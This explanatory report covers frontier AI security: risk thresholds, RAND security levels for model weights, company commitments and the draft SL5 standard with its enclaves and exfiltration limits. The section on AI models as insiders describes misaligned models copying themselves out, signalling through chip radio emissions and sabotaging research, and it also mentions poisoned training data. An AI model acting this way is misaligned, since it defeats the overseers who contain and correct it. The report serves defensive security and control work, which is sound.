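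An average also doesn't show whether harm comes from rare disasters or frequent smaller incidents. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster has the same expected cost as two extra $50 million attacks every year, but few people would find them equally acceptable. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents of different sizes.

### Should an estimate decide a release?

Everything in the example depends on the 3% figure, which someone has to estimate. Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, explain that this is difficult because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened, and because companies know most about what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company also has a strong incentive to underestimate the risk if it may release its model only when the estimate is 2.5%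 or lower.

They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would use risk thresholds to help set its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. If estimated risk exceeded a risk threshold, the company might also have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. GovAI researchers made the same argument to NIST about the first draft of AI 800-1, which recommended comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds to decide whether to deploy a model. They wanted NIST to stop using this comparison as the deciding test and to add guidance on capability thresholds.

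The main objection to capability thresholds, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, is that they capture whether harm is possible but often leave out circumstances that affect how likely it is, such as who the attackers are. This makes protections hard to justify or adjust. Murray and colleagues argue that without measuring the risk, nobody can know how far protections reduce it or whether they are enough. Koessler and colleagues concede part of this, and think that developers who consider only what a model could do, and not how likely that is, may set thresholds that are too strict.

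For now, Murray and colleagues' own results support GovAI's position. They asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors in one of their nine risk models, discuss their disagreements, and estimate again. The estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. They also varied more as the tasks that the AI could do became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems. Language models simulating experts gave lower estimates of total risk, with higher confidence, which is a problem for any company that hopes to automate the work. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

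Whoever has the final say on a release, a capability threshold should be based on an estimate of risk. A company that applies level 3 protections at a certain test score is already assuming that those protections are enough. If it writes down the estimate behind that assumption, other experts can say which number they dispute, not just that they disagree.

### Marginal risk and moving baselines

The $100 million in the worked example is a marginal risk. Developers like this measure for good reasons. A model that repeats what any search engine would return adds very little danger, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than the total. Koessler and colleagues say developers should state the increase as an amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks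 is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

The result of a marginal risk assessment depends heavily on the baseline. Developers can compare a new model with human performance, the technology of some past year, their own last model, or a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into two types, a world without modern AI and a world that already contains the most dangerous models available, and finds that developers do not consistently state which they use.

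If the baseline moves up with each release, small increases compound. Suppose that five successive models each add 10% to the risk left by the last, and that the company accepts each one because 10% seems small. Total risk rises by a factor of 1.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 1.61, which is an increase of 61%. Starting from the invented $200 million a year, it looks like this:

| Model | Expected harm per year | Added to the previous level | Added since the start |
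|---|---|---|---|
| First | $220 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Second | $242 million | $22 million | $42 million |
| Third | $266 million | $24 million | $66 million |
| Fourth | $293 million | $27 million | $93 million |
| Fifth | $322 million | $29 million | $122 million |

Every model passes a $50 million tolerance measured against its predecessor. Measured from the start, the third model breaks it.

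Using competitors' models as the baseline makes this worse, because no company controls how fast the baseline rises. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies' frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. For example, OpenAI's framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer.

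Such clauses rest on a reasonable argument that one company's expensive protections achieve little if a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. The company must also judge a rival's abilities and protections from outside, when it has trouble measuring its own. For accidents, such as a model giving dangerous health advice, harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company makes things worse even if the first was just as careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

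The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the danger of "risk creep" but warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards. This is a real commercial problem for a company acting alone, but a regulator could remove it by holding every developer to the same baseline.

Moving baselines also affect how much scrutiny a model gets. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing precautions for an open-weight model on how its ability compares with that of the best closed models, with only light measures for models well below that level. This saves effort, but as the best closed models improve, an open-weight model whose ability hasn't changed moves from heavy scrutiny to light. The framework also acknowledges that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm the model might do later.

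Developers could report the added risk against both the latest models and a fixed year, which would take one more column in a table like the one above. For its third model, the company in the example would then have to explain why $66 million of added harm was acceptable when its limit was $50 million.

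## Choosing a level of protection for model weights

The fictional developer whose model scored 60% on a set of hacking tasks had to keep its weights at security level 3. The scale of security levels comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on who might try to steal a frontier model and what it would take to stop them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. They listed 38 attack vectors (ways for a thief to get closer to the weights) in nine categories.

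Some attacks on model weights are mundane, such as guessing a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, picking up signals that leak from equipment, and sending in soldiers. Attacks can be cheap, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

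### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) according to their resources. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel, reprint the full definitions:

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
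| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on a standard operation |
| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Most capable states, on a top-priority operation |

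OC4 operations are not rare. The most capable states can each run more than 100 of them a year.

Each security level (SL) should stop the attacker class (OC) with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. RAND asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 to 5. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers had a realistic chance of carrying out the attack it protects against. Eight attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

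The levels are cumulative. At SL1, a company requires a second proof of identity at login, gives employees only the access they need, and logs who opens sensitive files. At SL2, it also keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and has outside experts test its defences. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

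SL3 adds protection against insiders. Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. The company also sets decoys that raise an alarm when somebody touches them. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) describes a 2024 plan to use fake model weights as decoys. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that a thief who defeats one still faces the other.

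At SL4, the company no longer relies on ordinary software at the most critical points. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system, and the chips use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. The number of independent layers rises to four, and other departments can't pressure the security team into compromises. SL5 has eight layers, a completely isolated network and supervision of everybody who enters. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to build it.

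RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that implements every SL4 measure has therefore followed informed advice, but it has no proof that those measures would keep out an intelligence agency.

### Who, what, how long and at what cost

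RAND leaves the choice of protection level to the developer, who first has to consider who would want the model. A criminal might want a hacking tool, while a state might want to catch up with a rival. Even a harmless model can attract a state, because stealing it is much cheaper than training one. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $78 million, almost eight times the budget of an OC4 operation.

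The choice also depends on what a thief could do with the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), so the main limit on the harm is what the model can do. The developer can use its capability tests and risk estimates to judge that harm.

The developer must also consider how long the weights will be worth guarding. Their secrecy loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, suggests that this has already happened to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking ability, but the blogger considers the freely available GLM 5.3 equally capable. Whether or not the blogger is right, a model's lead may last for months, while some SL4 and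 SL5 measures take years to put in place. A developer should therefore choose a level of protection that suits the models it expects to have when those measures are ready.

Finally, RAND finds that cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. The lost time could easily cost more than the equipment. Suppose that a developer employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each per year, and that approvals and clumsier tools take 20 minutes out of each eight-hour day. These invented figures give a loss of about $42 million a year, not counting equipment.

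### A worked case

In a hypothetical case, tests show that a new model can guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a known biological weapon. The model's weights take up two terabytes, 300 employees can read the file, and three cloud providers hold copies.

This ability would help small groups without their own experts, such as terrorists, most of whom fall into OC3 or below. A state weapons programme already has biologists and would gain less, although it might steal the model for other reasons and then lose control of its copy. The developer chooses SL3 because any of its 300 employees could be the thief, which makes SL2 insufficient.

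It starts by finding every copy of the weights and deleting the ones nobody needs. It then gives most researchers a tool for running and testing the model without downloading it. Perhaps 20 people can still reach the file itself, and only with a colleague's approval.

The developer can also adopt a measure from SL4 and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes would take 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well a limit works depends largely on how the model is used, since a popular service sends out a lot of text in which stolen data could be hidden.

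Next, the developer hires a skilled outside team to try to steal the weights file, starting with an ordinary employee's login. If the team succeeds, the developer isn't at SL3, even if it has met every item on its checklist. Postponing the launch until the problem is fixed would help only a little. It would keep copies off additional machines, but the existing file could still be stolen. Encrypting the weights, taking them offline and dividing the key between several people would be safer. This would also stop all work on the model, so the developer has a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly.

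SL3 would not be enough for a model that could replace the developer's own researchers, because any state trying to catch up would want it badly and SL3 isn't built to stop a state. But the developer couldn't reach SL4 in a few weeks. RAND generally advises companies to get one level working well before paying for the next, but to start slow projects early if they will need several levels within a few years. The developer would therefore need to order special hardware, and hire people who have defended systems against intelligence agencies, well before a test shows that the model needs them.

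### What companies have promised

Of the twelve companies with safety frameworks, all but the South Korean company Naver included measures to protect weights in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The commitments differed greatly in how much they would let an outsider check:

| Company | Commitment on weights in December 2025 |
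|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for its first weapons and hacking thresholds, SL3 if a model greatly speeds up AI research, SL4 recommended if it automates that research |
| OpenAI | Six areas of security practice, including access management and auditing, for models with "High" capability |
| Meta | For the most dangerous models, access for a few experts and protection as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
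| Microsoft | Protection of high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| xAI | Protection against a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state |
| Amazon | Existing measures, including encrypted copies and hardware security keys |
| G42 | Four levels, the highest of which resists theft attempts with state support |
| Magic | Protection based on RAND's advice, first against non-state attackers and eventually against states |
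| Cohere | General security controls, with tighter access to unreleased weights |
| NVIDIA | Access limited at first to essential staff |

Microsoft and xAI name a type of attacker, so an assessor could hire a team with similar skills and see whether it can break in. Meta's wording lets the company decide what is commercially practicable. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale, which makes its goals unusually clear. But SL2 seems too low for a model that could help with weapons, because RAND does not design that level to stop insiders.

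Similar labels can also mislead, because they may cover different threats. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, while Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. G42's level 3 is meant to resist state-supported attacks, which RAND would expect only from SL4 or above.

Anthropic has since changed its commitments considerably. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It considers security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" likely to be necessary for two more dangerous kinds of model: those that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of these types, and those that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends this level of security for the whole industry but does not commit to adopting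 it alone. It promises to pursue ambitious security research and to match the recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so.

This replaced a firmer promise in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Google DeepMind attached a similar condition to SL4, saying that the field as a whole must adopt it.

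The argument is reasonable when several companies have similar models, because a spy agency can steal from whichever is least secure, and one company's expensive defences achieve little. The argument is much less convincing for a company with a clear lead, because no competitor has equivalent weights to steal. It would also suffer most from a theft, which gives it a selfish reason to pay for SL4.

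Version 2.2 had itself weakened an earlier promise about which insiders ASL-3 must protect against. Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision, but RAND meant SL3 to protect against attackers such as a senior researcher with broad access.

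### How secure are the weights today?

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys, and hourly identity checks for staff with special privileges. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also says that it doesn't defend against sophisticated insiders or states using newly discovered chains of software flaws, and that no other frontier developer does either. If so, every frontier developer is below SL4.

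Anthropic is more open here than most, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so readers can't tell whether two-person approval applies to everybody or has an exception for, for example, the engineers who run the training cluster. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from thieves, but an independent reviewer could read the caveats in private and publish an opinion on the level of protection reached without describing the weaknesses.

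A lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that model weights are secure. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that discovers a theft may also not disclose it.

According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use unreleased models for about two weeks. They did not reach the weights, but the incident shows how outsiders can get close to them. Anthropic closed the gap on the day it learned of it, though this depended on someone noticing the problem.

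### Why know-how is harder to protect

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to build. They drew on 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, most carried over from the report on weights. The six new ones include looking over an employee's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of researchers in conversation, and learning them from former employees.

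Training techniques are harder to protect than model weights. A weights file of several terabytes is hard to steal unnoticed, but a researcher can explain a valuable technique in a few sentences of conversation, which limits on outgoing data can't prevent. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but engineers have to know the techniques they use, and traces of those techniques end up in code, messages, slides and laptops. An internal AI coding assistant can also reveal a technique to an employee who isn't supposed to see it.

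Stolen know-how can be worth more than a stolen model because it also applies to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 per year (2^(12/8)), so a thief with a year's worth of insights could do with 100 chips what would otherwise take 280. But the thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, while someone with stolen weights can run the model right away.

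The researchers propose five insight security levels (ISLs), matched to the same five attackers. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. ISL3 adds formal compartments, codewords and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, the company shields rooms against radio signals, restricts foreign travel and searches people as they leave. ISL5 includes living quarters on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments.

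A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It could choose SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. But thieves have gone after insights before. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and exposed design details, and that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets.

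### Safety research and the concentration of power

Strict security could slow the research that makes models safer. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people may need to examine its inner workings, compare several versions and discuss the results with colleagues elsewhere. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

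Much of the conflict between securing weights and doing safety research is avoidable. Safety researchers usually need to run measurements on a model, not copy its weights, and RAND argues that well-designed interfaces can greatly reduce the loss of productivity. Unless the company builds tools that its own safety researchers and outside researchers can use, the security rules will stop their work in practice. With good tools, the burden of SL3 seems justified to keep a dangerous model from criminals.

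The objection is much stronger against ISL4 and ISL5. Safety research depends on combining ideas from different teams, which compartments are designed to prevent. A researcher who can't know how a colleague trained a model may also miss the cause of its behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that supporters of strict measures mostly accepted that the drawbacks were serious, but disagreed with critics over whether the benefits outweighed them. A company could reduce the damage by keeping safety findings outside the strictest compartments unless they reveal how to build a more capable model.

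Secrecy also concentrates power. If only 20 people can access the most capable model in the world, few others can see what they do with it. A company that relies on a government to achieve SL5 may also find it hard to refuse that government's requests. Weak security is a bad remedy, though, because theft gives the model to whoever is best at stealing, quite possibly another state's intelligence agency, rather than to the public.

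Some security measures can restrain powerful people inside a company. Two-person approval applies to a chief executive as well as a junior engineer if the company enforces it properly, and Anthropic recommends internal controls that would bind even the chief executive once models can automate AI research. But confidentiality agreements for each compartment and company review of what staff publish, which belong to ISL3 and ISL4, could silence an employee who sees the model being misused. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, so a company that follows their levels in order would have it in place before asking anyone to sign those agreements.

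## Building the strictest protections for model weights

SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was not yet achievable in 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning that level into controls that a company could put in a building plan or a contract. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators. Version 0.1, from March 2026, has 43 controls in 10 families. The web edition, also titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (SL5 Task Force, 2026) and updated on 4 June, also has 43 controls, and no later version had appeared by early December.

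The draft assumes an attacker from RAND's top class, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use the access to other people's systems that a state has built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues intend the draft mainly for a company close to automating AI research. Customers couldn't reach a model kept under these rules, but they expect such a company to get more value from its model's research than from selling access to it.

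A state might attack that company even if the state already had an equally good model. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) argued that once models do most AI research, progress could become so fast that a developer set back by sabotage might never catch up. The draft therefore aims to keep models intact and running as well as secret.

### Why the draft is an overlay

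Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Many of those controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in. Control SC-7(21), for example, requires an organisation to isolate parts of its system that support particular functions, with blanks for the parts and the functions. The overlay fills in the blanks. The parts to isolate are the computers with direct access to a protected model's weights, and the functions include training the model, running it and studying how it works. An assessor can check the isolation by looking for a computer outside the isolated area that can open the weights.

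High-security organisations already use SP 800-53, so they can adopt an overlay without learning a new system and can easily see what it adds. NIST is developing its own AI overlays. Its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to later work. Those subjects take up much of the SL5 draft.

FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by an American think tank, explains why the catalogue needs additions for AI. SP 800-53 and other common standards don't define weights, or the checkpoints that developers save during training, as critical data. They also rely on inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network, but most traffic in a training cluster runs between chips, over connections that have no inspection points and at speeds that can make monitoring infeasible.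 Few data centre standards outside classified work deal adequately with signals that leak from equipment. FAI still considers the existing controls a sound foundation and also recommends overlays.

The 43 controls in version 0.1 cover only measures that take years to prepare. SL5 would require many others, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. Ten of the 43 begin with an instruction to apply NIST's general supply chain guidance and add little that is specific to AI.

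### Inside a weight enclave

The draft has five parts: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security. The network part contains its most distinctive idea, the weight enclave.

A company first builds a private network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. This network can join several sites over encrypted links. One site could be a research office in San Francisco, if it meets all the SL5 requirements, including those for the building. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic. Within the private network, the company then isolates the computers that need direct access to the weights in groups called weight enclaves. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility.

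Suppose a researcher asks a protected model to design an experiment. The model works on the request inside the enclave and sends back only the answer, which the company can shorten by first removing the model's intermediate reasoning. The experiment runs outside the enclave, on a confined machine in the wider private network, where code doesn't need a full human review. The model could also send out only a high-level plan for less capable models to carry out.

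Studying the model's inner workings is harder because it requires the weights, so researchers have to work inside the enclave, where the draft bans interactive coding. Every program must pass tests and receive a cryptographic signature before it runs. A researcher used to trying 20 small changes in an afternoon might have to submit each one for approval. The company could approve a flexible set of measuring tools in advance, although each extra tool would give an attacker more to exploit.

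### How slow the exit must be

The company uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than that, whatever the method of attack. The limit therefore works even if nobody notices the theft.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte. A byte is eight bits, so the weights come to 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, copying them takes:

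8 trillion ÷ 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

| Speed limit | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years |

A skilled thief could easily go unnoticed for nine days. After two and a half years, the model would probably be obsolete. These times assume that the thief can use the connection's full capacity. A thief who hides the stolen data in normal traffic and gets a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long.

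A limit of 100 kilobits per second is only about twice the speed of a dial-up modem, but at roughly four bytes per token it allows about 3,000 tokens of text a second, or 270 million a day. Shared among 1,000 researchers, that is 270,000 tokens each per day, far more than one person would read. Thousands of AI agents writing code around the clock could still exceed the limit.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the model's output text, which usually shrinks much more than weights do, so that the company can set a stricter limit on outgoing data. It also proposes having a weaker model write the full text, while the most capable model only answers the weaker model's short questions. But thieves can also compress the weights, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that a smaller copy takes less time to get out.

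The limit protects only large files, so it would not stop someone from stealing a few lines of code that contain a valuable training technique. A thief could also collect the model's answers and train an imitation on them. Thiergart and colleagues accept that a company needs other controls if its outputs aren't much smaller than its model.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining speed limits with checks on outgoing traffic. One simple rule is that every message leaving the server must match a request that came in. A thief inside the company would then need an accomplice outside to send requests, and identity checks on users would make that accomplice easier to find.

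Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit on how fast data can leave, because it depends on the model's size and the attacker. They also don't specify how often a company must test its defences by trying to get data out. An assessor can therefore measure a company's limit but can't tell from the draft whether it is low enough. A later version could fix this without choosing a speed, for example by requiring that the smallest useful copy of the model take at least three years to transfer out.

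### Training across several sites

Some developers train one model in several data centres at once. Each site processes part of the data and works out how to adjust the weights, and the sites then combine their adjustments. A full set of adjustments has one number for every weight, so it can be as large as the model.

If two sites exchanged 8 trillion bits of adjustments once a minute, they would need 133 gigabits per second, more than a million times the 100-kilobit limit. Even one exchange a day would need 93 megabits per second, and a connection that fast could carry the whole model out in a day. Sites can compress their adjustments or exchange them less often, but training would still conflict with the limit, because the traffic it needs is about the same size as the file the company wants to keep from leaving.

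The draft bans direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large to send within the speed limit must travel on encrypted drives under physical protection. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could send each other their adjustments by courier once a day. They accept that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible.

The SL5 standard leaves open whether two or more encryption devices in series could protect a long-distance link from attack by a state. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, NIST's July draft also warns that attackers could intercept traffic between sites. If the links prove safe enough, a later version of the standard might relax its restriction on them. Otherwise, a company that wants to meet SL5 would have to fit its training into one enormous site or learn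 to train with very little communication between sites.

### Buildings and chips

The physical rules come from ICD 705, the US directive on rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Any computer that can access protected information must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

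Equipment that processes protected models also goes into shielded racks. The specification calls for 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. It is still unclear whether the racks need that much.

One weakness is that a company's own security chief can certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Refusing to certify a site could delay an expensive training run, which gives the security chief a reason to approve it, so an outside inspector would be easier to trust.

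The machine part covers the specialised chips that train and run models. Each chip sits in a server whose main processor, the host, sends it data and instructions. Under the draft, the chip must keep the weights secret even from a host that an attacker controls. It must control its own memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, and refuse any code without a valid signature.

Commercial chips don't yet meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected part of the host's processor, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Guards and sealed rooms can make up for some of these weaknesses, but they don't protect against an authorised technician who tampers with a chip.

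Signed code leaves another gap because an attacker who controls the host might run approved operations in an unusual order that leaks data, even though each operation is harmless alone. The chip could check the order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the company could merge small operations into larger ones and check each as a whole. This needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to build.

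### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that US officials complete for a security clearance. For the two highest levels, the company also interviews the applicant and their referees. The company rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitors people more closely as their access grows. At least one custodian must take part in any two-person approval involving the weights.

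Thiergart argued in 2025 that government clearances would be unworkable for AI companies because they take too long, many of the technical staff aren't US citizens, and dividing secrets into compartments, as is usual, would slow research too much. The private system avoids some of these problems but is worse at finding spies. Thiergart and colleagues call it the strongest approximation a private company can manage, and doubt that it is enough. They also ask whether California and Illinois laws would permit the monitoring and how to screen foreign citizens to the same standard.

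The supply chain rules cover counterfeit parts, inspections, alternative suppliers and data. A company training a model needs large amounts of outside text and code, which an attacker may have altered to plant a hidden weakness in the model. All such material must first go to a physically separate staging area. Software screens it there, and people review some or all of what the software flags.

This screening can't be relied on yet. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. Staging still helps because it gives the company one place to check everything and to recheck old material when detection improves. But no one has to review data that the software doesn't flag, and well-made poisoned data will look ordinary.

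### AI models as insiders

The draft treats misaligned models, which pursue aims that their developers don't want, as a kind of insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for them, but many of its measures against states would also help. The speed limit, for example, slows both spies and models that try to copy themselves out. The authors think advanced models might also learn to send messages by changing their chips' radio emissions, which shielded racks would block.

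Sabotage is harder to stop because a company automating its research will give the model permission to write code and run experiments. A misaligned model could spoil the results without crossing any boundary. It could also produce so much code that the people who sign it stop reading it carefully. Thiergart considers strong containment useful mainly for buying time, and said in 2025 that no system could hold a superintelligent AI indefinitely.

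### Why the work has to start years ahead

Some of the strictest protections for model weights take longer to put in place than new password rules, which a company can introduce in a day. A company can't quickly add continuous shielding to a finished data centre, and it can't add memory protection to a chip already sent for manufacture. Chip security features take years to develop, so buyers need to ask for them while the maker is still designing the chip. A vetting programme needs trained investigators and legal advice before it can clear its first custodian.

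The Task Force therefore wants companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This is less disruptive than running at SL5 from the start, because researchers keep their normal tools until the decision. Companies still have to pay early for buildings and hardware that they may never need at that level.

The target may be too late. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happened, the model that most needs SL5 would exist at least a year before the protections were in place. The company would have to delay the model or rely on whatever parts of SL5 it could install quickly.

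Companies and the Task Force are testing parts of these protections. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from a research training programme, describes prototype data centres that the team is building in coordination with frontier developers. Planned work there includes measuring how productive researchers are without an outside connection.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a similar plan to simulate, on a very small scale, isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how isolation affects productivity, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It gave no figure for the lost productivity and had not focused on physical security. The prototypes can therefore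 help Anthropic learn whether researchers could tolerate isolation, but not whether the site is secure against physical intrusion.

### Can a company resist a state alone?

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view that SL5 would probably need government help. Two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to a *Financial Times* report of 4 December relayed by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the US government must treat these companies' security as its own national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

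*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes actions the US government could take. Nevo thinks companies will spend too little on security if left alone, because a company suffers only part of the harm from an attack. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state saves for wartime does the company no harm in peacetime. Heavy spending on security also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

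Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a two- to three-year programme that would fill several of the gaps in the Task Force's draft:

| Gap | Nevo's proposal |
|---|---|
| Limited private vetting | Government agencies develop screening for AI staff, with changes to employment law if necessary |
| Chips open to physical attack | Agencies release protective technology to industry and fund research on more secure chips |
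| Companies certify themselves | Intelligence and military hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that private testers can't copy |
| No suitable building | The government funds small pilot sites, followed by full-scale SL5 data centres |

The full-scale data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The pilots would come first, and would run models but not pretrain them. In an emergency, a pilot could also house a finished model that turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous. That would be useful, but the model would already have spent months in a less secure training cluster, and a state that had copied a late checkpoint wouldn't need to break into the pilot.

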